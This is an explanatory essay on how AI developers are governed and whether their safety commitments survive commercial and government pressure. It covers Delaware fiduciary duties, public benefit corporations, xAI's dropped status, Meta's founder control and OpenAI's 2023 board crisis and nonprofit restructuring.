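# How AI developers are governed, and whether their safety commitments hold under commercial and government pressure

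## What it takes for a company to keep a safety commitment

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have made public safety commitments. These are promises to limit what they build, release or allow, with safety as the stated reason. The companies have said which tests a model must pass before release, when they would stop training one, and what they will not let customers do with it. Many of these commitments are voluntary, and the company that wrote them can usually change them.

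Keeping a safety commitment can be expensive. By February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to accept a term letting the US Department of War use them for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can bar a supplier from government contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that two courts have since disagreed about the designation, and that Anthropic has warned investors it could lose customers over the dispute.

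### Who decides

Stockholders own a company's shares, directors make up its board, and executives run it. Like many large American companies, Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its default rules come from Delaware's statute.

Stockholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting. Under Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the provisions after it, the candidates with the most votes win, and each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director, with or without a reason. Stockholders have the most influence through the annual election, according to *DGCL Sec. 211* in Open Casebook's online law textbook.

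Stockholders have much less power between elections. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the company's business under the direction of the board, which sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the chief executive. The chief executive and the other officers schedule releases, sign contracts and write the usage policies. A stockholder who wants a model on sale sooner therefore cannot order it, but can complain, sell the shares, or vote for different directors, who could appoint a new chief executive to move the date.

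Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties of care and loyalty, but these generally don't force them to take every profitable exception to a safety promise. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's website, describes the "business judgment rule", under which a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out to be unwise, if most directors have no conflicting interest and they decide carefully and in good faith. This gives a board a lot of freedom to either keep a costly commitment or drop it.

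A company can write different rules into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh interests besides stockholders' returns, and a trust of financially disinterested people who elect most of the board. It also matters who can change a commitment. Executives can generally amend a policy they issued themselves, but if the policy requires the board's approval for any change, they have to persuade directors, who can fire them.

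### What a developer can promise

In a commitment on training, a company promises not to start or continue building a model of a certain ability until it has certain safeguards. The commitment takes effect before there is a product to sell, and outsiders can rarely see whether the company is keeping it, because training happens inside data centres.

Under a release commitment, a company can build a model but must not release it until the model passes stated tests or the safeguards work. The public can see when the model is released, but can see the test results only if the company publishes them.

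Commitments to restrict customers' use work differently. They are terms in a contract or usage policy, and they apply after the customer has access to the model. The customer knows exactly what the terms say and may want them removed more than anyone else does. To enforce them, the developer also needs to see some of what the customer is doing, which a military customer, for example, may not allow.

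### Who asks for an exception

Investors who object to a safeguard can pay less for the company's stock, so they rarely need to demand that the company drop it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the share sale that public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Neither article shows an investor asking for an exception, but both show that people who price the company treat its safeguards as a possible cost.

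Suppliers add to the commercial pressure, because AI developers buy computing power on long contracts. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. With bills that large, leaving a model unreleased for a quarter is more serious than it would be for a company with few fixed costs. A supplier may also hold stock in the developer. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mostly by its strategic business partners.

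Competition puts pressure on safety commitments because a company that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor that releases first, and it bears that loss alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would accept most forms of slowing down only if the whole industry slowed down too.

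Customer pressure comes mainly from annoyance at safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two launches in September 2026. OpenAI warned that safeguards on its Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, while Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions for its new models. A drop of that size could come from a more accurate filter or a more lenient one, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

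Governments are unusual because they can be a company's customer, regulator and punisher at once. Their rules can also change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives the example of a 2023 US order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement ended after a change of administration. A company that had relied on the order to hold its rivals to the same standard would then have been the only one still meeting it.

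### Why an easy promise becomes a hard one

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who shared the 2004 Nobel prize in economics, called this difficulty the time consistency problem. A policymaker announces the policy that looks best in advance, while the announcement can still influence what other people do. Once they have acted on it, a different policy looks better. *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (Nobel Prize, 2004) gives the example of a government that promises a tax cut for investment. Once firms have built factories in response, the factories will stand whether or not the tax cut survives, so the government is tempted to withdraw it and collect the revenue.

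A safety commitment can follow the same course. A young company that promises to hold back dangerous models gives up almost nothing, because it doesn't have any yet. It benefits immediately, as researchers who care about safety join, cautious customers sign contracts, and legislators may feel less urgency to act. Some years later, the company has a model that the promise covers. By then it has received much of the benefit but has yet to make the sacrifice. It may therefore be tempted to break a promise it made sincerely. In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, too, the policymaker's goals stay the same and only the circumstances of the choice change.

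*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses similar reasoning to conclude that a company that sincerely wants to put safety first still cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, because shareholders will press it to cut corners. That seems too strong. A promise is credible only if the company would face consequences for breaking it, and a court is just one possible source of those consequences.

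CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements whose sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down. It describes four kinds. "Tying hands" means making a promise to an audience that will punish the sender for breaking it, as when a developer publicly commits to test its models. "Sunk costs" are paid at the outset, for example on testing facilities. "Installment costs" are paid later, as with continuing verification. "Reducible costs" are paid up front but can be earned back, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret. A testing laboratory that a company has already paid for is some evidence of its intentions, but the money is gone whether or not the company ignores the results. A public promise affects that later choice because the company can still avoid punishment by keeping its word.

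A penalty may not change a company's incentives enough to make it keep a safety commitment. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Two of the obstacles they describe apply reasonably well to companies. First, the stakes can grow until a penalty that once looked heavy becomes trivial. Second, the decision-makers change, and so do the aims of those who stay. A chief executive can make a promise sincerely but, by the time it falls due, have left the company or become much richer and have different advisers.

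### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, a developer has promised not to release a model until a certain safeguard works. The safeguard is three months late, and releasing the model now would bring in $500 million of extra profit. The company estimates a 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty, or an expected penalty of $100 million. It also expects to lose $150 million in profit from customers who trust it less and to spend $100 million replacing staff who resign. These expected costs total $350 million, so the company would expect to be $150 million better off by breaking the promise.

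Breaking the promise pays when *G > pF + T + S*, where *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of a penalty, *F* its size, *T* the cost of lost trust and *S* the cost of lost staff. Each row of the table changes one number from the starting case.

| Change (amounts in $ million) | Gain | Expected penalty | Lost trust | Lost staff | Net gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 100 | 150 | 100 | +150 |
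| A law raises the chance of a penalty from 10% to 30% | 500 | 300 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| The board requires publication of every exception, so more customers find out | 500 | 100 | 400 | 100 | −100 |
| A rival holds back its own model too | 300 | 100 | 150 | 100 | −50 |
| A rival releases without the safeguard, so customers have nowhere safer to go | 500 | 100 | 50 | 100 | +250 |
| The market grows tenfold | 5,000 | 100 | 150 | 100 | +4,650 |

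The row where a rival holds back assumes, debatably, that the main gain from releasing early is keeping customers from leaving for a competitor. If the main gain is having the market to itself for three months, a rival's restraint makes cheating more profitable for the company, and the number should go up. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily customers switch.

The last row illustrates the worry Patell and Guest raise about states. With $5 billion at stake and a 10% chance of enforcement, the fine would have to exceed $47.5 billion for waiting to be the better choice. A fixed fine set when the industry was small would be too low to change the decision.

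The table also omits harm to people outside the company. Suppose the missing safeguard creates a 2% chance of $15 billion in damage that the company would never have to pay for, an expected harm of $300 million. Counting that harm in full makes the release $150 million worse than waiting, but directors who count only the company's own money will go ahead.

No board has figures this precise, and people do not always decide by adding them up. Some executives would refuse certain requests however much money was at stake. Others might gain personally from a release while the stockholders pay the fine. But the calculation shows why people whose values haven't changed might keep a promise one year and abandon it the next.

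### Four ways it can turn out

A commitment is tested when someone with power over the company asks it to drop the commitment, or when keeping it becomes costly. If the company followed the text and lost something by doing so, the commitment was kept at a cost. If the company acted against the text while it was still in force, the commitment was broken. If the company changed or withdrew the text without ever formally breaking it, the commitment was rewritten. A commitment that nobody pushed the company to drop, and that cost little to keep, is untested. Deciding which category a real case belongs in requires the wording in force at the time, some evidence of the pressure, and a record of what the company then did.

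Many safety promises have never been tested, and these are easy to mistake for kept ones. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". An invented example shows why she is right. Suppose half of all developers are firm and half would give way under pressure. Without pressure they all behave alike, so good conduct, however long it lasts, leaves the chance that a given company is firm at 50%. Then a big customer demands an exception. If 90% of the firm companies and 20% of the others refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a company is firm to about 82% (0.9 divided by 1.1).

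Compliance scorecards are limited evidence of whether companies will keep their commitments under pressure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The grades are based on what companies disclosed publicly, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing it. A high grade also doesn't show whether the company would have behaved the same way with a large contract at stake.

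Rewritten commitments are the hardest to judge, because a company that wants to escape a promise will say it has learned something, just as a company with a good reason to revise its policy would. There are good reasons to revise a safety policy. Its writers may have set a threshold before anyone knew how to measure the ability in question, or required a test that turned out to measure nothing useful. A company that could never correct its policy would end up following a bad one. Kydland and Prescott recognized this drawback of strict rules, which leave policymakers unable to respond to events that nobody foresaw.

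Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the abilities of its models to required safeguards, is open to both readings. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, the first version already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones, and within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 for that reason. The commentary adds that every step of the loosening came at a higher company valuation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that an honest correction would also have coincided with a higher one. The loss of numerical limits is better evidence, because it makes the next breach harder for outsiders to spot.

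Specific timing can help show why a company revised a commitment. A revision looks like maintenance if it comes well before any model reaches the old limit, but like a retreat if it comes weeks before a release that the old text would have blocked. The company would then need strong evidence to dispel that impression. It could publish the test results or research that changed its mind, dated before the commercial need arose. It could also show that it tightened other rules where the evidence supported doing so, since honest errors should leave some rules too strict and others too loose. It matters who approved the change, whether any of them had no financial stake in it, and whether the new text is as easy to check as the old. Internal messages from the weeks before the decision would often settle whether the change was a retreat, but outsiders seldom see them unless a court case or a departing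 employee makes them public.

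## What corporate law lets directors do

Delaware law usually lets directors of an ordinary corporation keep a costly safety commitment, as long as they can connect it to the company's long-term value. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't need that connection. But the law rarely forces them to put safety first, and the public has no right to sue them when they don't.

### Duties in an ordinary corporation

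Directors have two fiduciary duties. Under the duty of care, they should inform themselves and think before they vote. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they serve. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) explained at length whose interests those are. Laster is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, had sued the company's directors. He argued that most stockholders own shares in many companies, so directors who owe a duty to "stockholders" should do what is best for the whole economy and shouldn't raise Meta's profits by harming everyone else. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company and must try to maximize its value over the long term.

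Harm to outsiders therefore counts only indirectly. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider how a decision affects society, because a company that becomes a pariah won't create lasting value for its owners. His opinion also quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, as saying that directors may consider other interests only as far as doing so is rationally related to stockholders' welfare.

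In practice, courts enforce this limit loosely. Lawyers distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies afterwards. The business judgment rule is a very forgiving standard of review. The hypothetical developer from the previous section would be $150 million worse off if it kept its promise to delay a model, but the delay would spare outsiders an expected $300 million of harm. Its directors could delay and explain that an accident might have driven away customers or brought in harsh regulation, and a court wouldn't check their calculations. Their legal position would be weaker if the minutes recorded that the delay would never pay off for stockholders and that they had chosen it purely for the public's sake, but few boards would write that down.

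The duty becomes narrower when directors decide to sell the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, they must then try to get the highest price. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, explained in *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome in the Twitter Sale* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that the doctrine applies only once the board has put the company up for sale or entered a deal that would hand control to a new owner. Until then, the board can refuse any offer. Gordon gives the example of a chemical company that filters its waste more thoroughly than the law requires. Its board can turn down a high bid from a buyer who plans to install a cheaper filter.

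### What public benefit status would have changed at Twitter

Elon Musk started buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and offered in April to buy the whole company. The board adopted a poison pill, which makes a takeover without the board's consent extremely expensive, but on 25 April it agreed to sell for $54.20 a share. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, calculated that this price was about 38% above the share price before news of the deal, a total gain of $11.4 billion for stockholders.

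Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had no choice but to accept Musk's offer because the price was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. He said refusing would have breached their fiduciary duties, even if they had considered Musk the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer.

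Other scholars think the directors did have a choice. Gordon wrote that the law did not require them to accept Musk's offer, and that they could have kept the poison pill in place until stockholders elected a new board. Twitter elected only a third of its directors each year, so he estimated that Musk could not have won control before the 2024 meeting. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that the board could have blocked the sale before signing, by calling the price inadequate or the buyer a threat to the company's culture.

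Much would have depended on the directors' reason for refusing. If they had said that Twitter would be worth more in a few years, a court would very probably have deferred to them. If they had admitted that stockholders would never see $54.20 again, and refused anyway to protect users, Gadinis's worry would have been serious. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given the second reason openly.

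Public benefit status might also have changed how Twitter's leaders negotiated the sale. Bebchuk and colleagues found that they didn't negotiate even informal pledges to keep the company's stated values, and apparently never asked Musk what he planned to do with the staff. A week after the deal closed in October, he fired about half of the 7,500 employees. Paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people who lost their jobs would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of what stockholders other than Musk gained. The law protects a public benefit board only if its decision is informed, so directors who never asked about the buyer's plans would have been harder to defend. But they could still have asked, disliked the answer and sold, and only the stockholders who had just collected the premium could have sued them for it.

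### The public benefit statute

Delaware's rules for these companies fill only eight sections, 361 to 368, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. A company must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The law defines this broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The examples range from artistic and religious effects to scientific and technological ones, so an AI developer could name the advancement of science as its benefit without mentioning safety.

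Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. It doesn't rank or weight them, so a board can plausibly claim to have balanced them whether it puts safety well ahead of profit or profit well ahead of safety.

Directors are protected if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares doesn't by itself create a conflict of interest. Twitter's outside directors made about $93 million from the company's sale, nearly all of it on shares and options they held, but they would not have lost this protection because of those shareholdings alone.

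Section 365 also limits directors' personal liability. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance interests properly has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith for this purpose. Such a director will often pay no damages, even after losing the case.

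The hypothetical developer's board now has more freedom. It can delay the model and record in the minutes that it did so for the public's sake, at the stockholders' expense. It can also read the estimate of a 2% chance of $15 billion in damage, decide that the profits and the benefits to users matter more, and release the model. A court would probably uphold either decision. A board that released the model without looking at the test results would be at greater legal risk, because its decision wouldn't be informed.

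At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses the company's success. Section 366 lets a company commit in its certificate or bylaws to publishing the report, or to using an outside standard or certifier, but doesn't require any of these. A developer could therefore meet its reporting duty without publishing anything.

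**Who can sue.** Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares between them. If the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. H2O, an online law casebook, notes that Delaware sets no such minimum at ordinary corporations for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

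For a developer worth $1 trillion, the 2% threshold is $20 billion, so only its very largest investors could sue before it lists. After listing, a group of small investors could pool their holdings to reach the $2 million threshold, or 0.0002% of the company. Going public may increase the commercial pressure on a safety commitment, but it also lets far more people sue over the balancing duty. They would still need a reason to pay for a lawsuit that might well lower the value of their own shares if it succeeded.

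Nobody else can enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A user, a safety researcher or a town harmed by a model might have some other legal claim, but couldn't sue on the ground that the board had balanced badly. Stockholders don't seem to have used their right to enforce the duty much. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported that no court had ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars couldn't find a single enforcement case. The companies may have behaved well, but weak incentives to sue and a forgiving test would produce the same record.

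Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for a company to give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) includes the words "votes required" in the heading of section 363. The legislature removed the two-thirds rule in 2020, and section 363 now deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. A company now gives up the status through an ordinary amendment to its certificate, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve. Unless the certificate sets a higher threshold, anyone who controls both the board and most of the votes can end the status.

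### How xAI dropped the status

Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its public benefit status without most people noticing. Musk set it up in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. The company's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year, and required xAI to publish a report on its effect on the public. As written, these requirements were stricter than Delaware's, which call for a statement to stockholders every two years.

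xAI ended its public benefit status in May 2024, after about fourteen months. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported finding it in Nevada secretary of state records. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted that Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI when xAI made the change. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies with public benefit status in May 2025.

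The xAI case is good evidence that a controlled company can drop public benefit status easily and quietly, but weaker evidence about what the status does while a company has it. Nobody has identified a decision that xAI made differently because of its public benefit duties, or one that it reversed after dropping them. Nevada's rules also differ from Delaware's, so the case doesn't test the Delaware statute directly.

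SpaceX, which Musk also runs, has owned xAI since February 2026. Under Delaware's rules, public benefit status would mean very little in a wholly owned subsidiary, because the parent, as the only stockholder, would be the only one who could sue over the balancing duty and the only one whose vote was needed to end it.

### Founder control at Meta

Meta, which develops its own AI models, is an ordinary Delaware corporation whose founder can outvote all other shareholders combined. Its publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares, which only insiders hold, carry ten. According to Laster's 2024 opinion, Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the company's equity and had majority control. As a rough illustration, if all his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, then for every 100 shares he would have 136 votes against 86.4 for the rest, or about 61% of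 the total.

Zuckerberg can therefore ignore both investors who want faster releases and those who want more caution. At Meta's 2022 annual meeting, stockholders made four proposals about harms from the company's business, including effects on mental health. The board opposed all of them, citing $5 billion in safety spending. McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. Citing press reports of leaked documents, his complaint also alleged that Zuckerberg had refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced misinformation and violent content, because they would have lowered engagement. The court assumed the allegations were true only to decide whether McRitchie had a legal claim, and never tested them.

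Laster notes that a controlling stockholder who uses voting power must not harm the company or its minority stockholders knowingly or through gross negligence. This duty protects Meta's other investors, but it helps the public only when harming the public also harms the company.

If Meta had been a Delaware public benefit corporation when McRitchie sued, he could have argued that the board had failed to balance its users' interests against profit, provided he and his allies together held at least $2 million of shares. Zuckerberg's large shareholding wouldn't by itself have counted as a conflict of interest. The directors would have needed to show that they had informed themselves about the harms and made a choice that some sensible person could approve. If Zuckerberg no longer wanted the board to have this duty, he had the votes to approve an amendment removing it and to replace directors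 who wouldn't propose one.

A controlling founder committed to safety could do more for it than public benefit status does, because no investor could outvote or replace them. But that would last only as long as the founder stayed committed. For people who want directors to serve wider interests, Laster suggested writing that duty into the certificate of incorporation, but this also depends on whoever controls the vote.

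### For and against public benefit status

The best argument for the public benefit corporation is that it gives legal cover to directors who already want to be careful. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain that it lets Anthropic's board pursue both stockholders' returns and the company's stated mission, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". They were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design its governance, so they had a stake in presenting it well, but the statute's text supports them on this point. An investor who complains that a delay cost money can't win just by showing that the board put the public first. Lawyers can tell a nervous board this in advance, and that advice may matter more than any later court ruling.

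The form also gives other people a standard to hold the company to. Google's 2004 prospectus for going public included the motto "Don't Be Evil", but, as the Associated Press pointed out, the words weren't legally binding. A public benefit corporation states its purpose in its certificate and needs a stockholder vote to change that purpose. Employees and journalists can quote it when the company seems to be acting against it, and some investors may care too. The status probably also has some disadvantage for the company, which makes adopting it slightly more informative than adopting a motto. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", according to Fortune.

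Critics doubt that directors will use this freedom. Bebchuk and colleagues cite two earlier studies of company sales. The first covered more than 100 public companies acquired between 2000 and 2019 in states with constituency statutes, laws that allow directors to consider employees, customers and communities. The second covered more than 120 companies acquired in the first two years of the Covid pandemic. In both, corporate leaders negotiating a sale generally disregarded everyone but stockholders and themselves. The first study is more worrying for AI developers because its directors already had legal permission to protect other people and mostly didn't use it.

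The comparison is imperfect. Constituency statutes applied to companies whether or not their leaders cared about a mission, while a public benefit corporation chooses its form. Its balancing duty is also worded as an obligation, unlike most constituency statutes. And selling a company is unusually tempting, since directors collect a premium and then leave. Still, an AI company's directors may also face decisions worth billions to shareholders, including themselves.

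A vague purpose makes it hard to tell whether directors are using their freedom well. One developer could cite humanity's long-term benefit to release a powerful model that might speed up medical research, while another could cite the same purpose to withhold a similar model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that some people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Directors who sincerely believe this could still approve every profitable release.

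Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that a goal this open-ended can't be tied to incentives the way a profit target can. The usual fear is that people in charge of a mission will do too little for it, but Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors announced in 2021 that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. Unilever, the parent company, overrode them the next year and let the seller carry on indefinitely. The investors in that case couldn't remove the directors, but stockholders in a public benefit corporation normally can, so directors there are probably more likely to do too little for the mission than too much.

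Public benefit corporations have rarely operated at the scale of the leading AI developers. The Associated Press named Warby Parker (eyewear), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software) among the few publicly traded ones. All three are much smaller than OpenAI and Anthropic, and none has had to decide whether to withhold a product worth billions because it might harm people who never bought it.

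Existing law gives a developer several ways to make its PBC status more binding. Its certificate could require the company to publish its benefit statement every year and have an outsider check it against a fixed standard. The certificate could also state a purpose specific enough to show whether the company has failed to meet it, and require a large majority vote to abandon that purpose. It could provide that directors who fail to balance competing interests properly have acted in bad faith, which would expose them to paying damages. Each of these clauses would make the status harder to ignore, so their presence or absence is better evidence of a company's intentions than PBC status alone.

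## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a business

A charity controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The charity's board appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model. An ordinary public benefit corporation has no charity overseeing it in this way. The charity has nearly lost control twice. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. A year later OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control, but dropped the idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened.

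### The design of 2015 to 2019

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a research charity. Its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2017) included in a registration filed with California's charity regulator, set up a "non-stock corporation" in Delaware. Such a corporation has no shares, so it has no stockholders to elect or remove directors. OpenAI's directors instead chose their own colleagues and successors.

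The charity's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates and former OpenAI employees that opposed the later restructuring, stressed in *An Open Letter* that this is different from a mission to build AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, reflected this difference. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

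Donations couldn't pay for the computing power that large models needed, so in 2019 the directors created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

The charity also managed the subsidiary. According to a May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, the subsidiary's operating agreement gave the people in charge a primary duty to advance the mission. Delaware lets a limited liability company rewrite its managers' duties almost freely, so OpenAI could rank the mission above profit. The public benefit statute only requires directors to balance the two.

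### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the charity's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, removed him from the board and replaced Brockman as chair. Brockman quit the company that day. The board members who dismissed Altman announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

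The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them there unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees made the threat, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Even Sutskever signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, with two newcomers, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

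The board's legal power to dismiss Altman was never in much doubt. Four of six directors had voted for it, there were no stockholders to appeal to, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite the billions it had invested. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

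But the directors could not stop the staff from leaving. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so people who moved there could have continued much of the same work.

The directors could still legally have refused to give in. The employees' letter alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. A charity's directors might defend that in principle, since their duty is to the mission and the company is only a means to it. In this case, though, destroying the company would probably not have served the mission, because the same researchers would have been building the same kind of models inside an ordinary corporation, where no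 charity could have stopped a release.

### A safety check defeated, or a dismissal badly explained?

Some people think the board, the one safeguard that was supposed to work, used its power as intended and was defeated by people with money at stake. Part-time directors get most of their information about a company from its chief executive, so they can't oversee safety if they can't trust that information. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that she and her colleagues had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Former directors also testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

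Others see a personnel decision that the board handled terribly. Shear, whom the same directors had just appointed, said publicly that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors gave the company's 770 employees only one vague sentence to explain the removal of a popular leader.

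OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report, and the board that commissioned it had already taken Altman back, so the report's conclusions deserve some caution. Shear's statement is harder to dismiss. But a board can lose trust in a chief executive without any dispute over a particular model, and rightly conclude that it can no longer oversee safety. The directors probably had a legitimate reason and explained it very badly. It is much less clear whether a better explanation would have saved them, given what the employees stood to lose.

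The episode is much better evidence about who wins when the charity's board and the staff disagree than about whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model, because no release commitment was at stake that week.

### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority stockholder. It would have hired staff and funded charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

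Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started reviewing the idea in October of that year, when it was first reported. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 the company changed course. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to stay in control after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials.

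Not For Private Gain objected that control alone was not enough, because even if the nonprofit chose every director of a public benefit corporation, those directors would still have to balance the mission against stockholders' returns. The attorneys general partly fixed this problem before they let the deal close on 28 October 2025. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

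| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the powers above |
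| The nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

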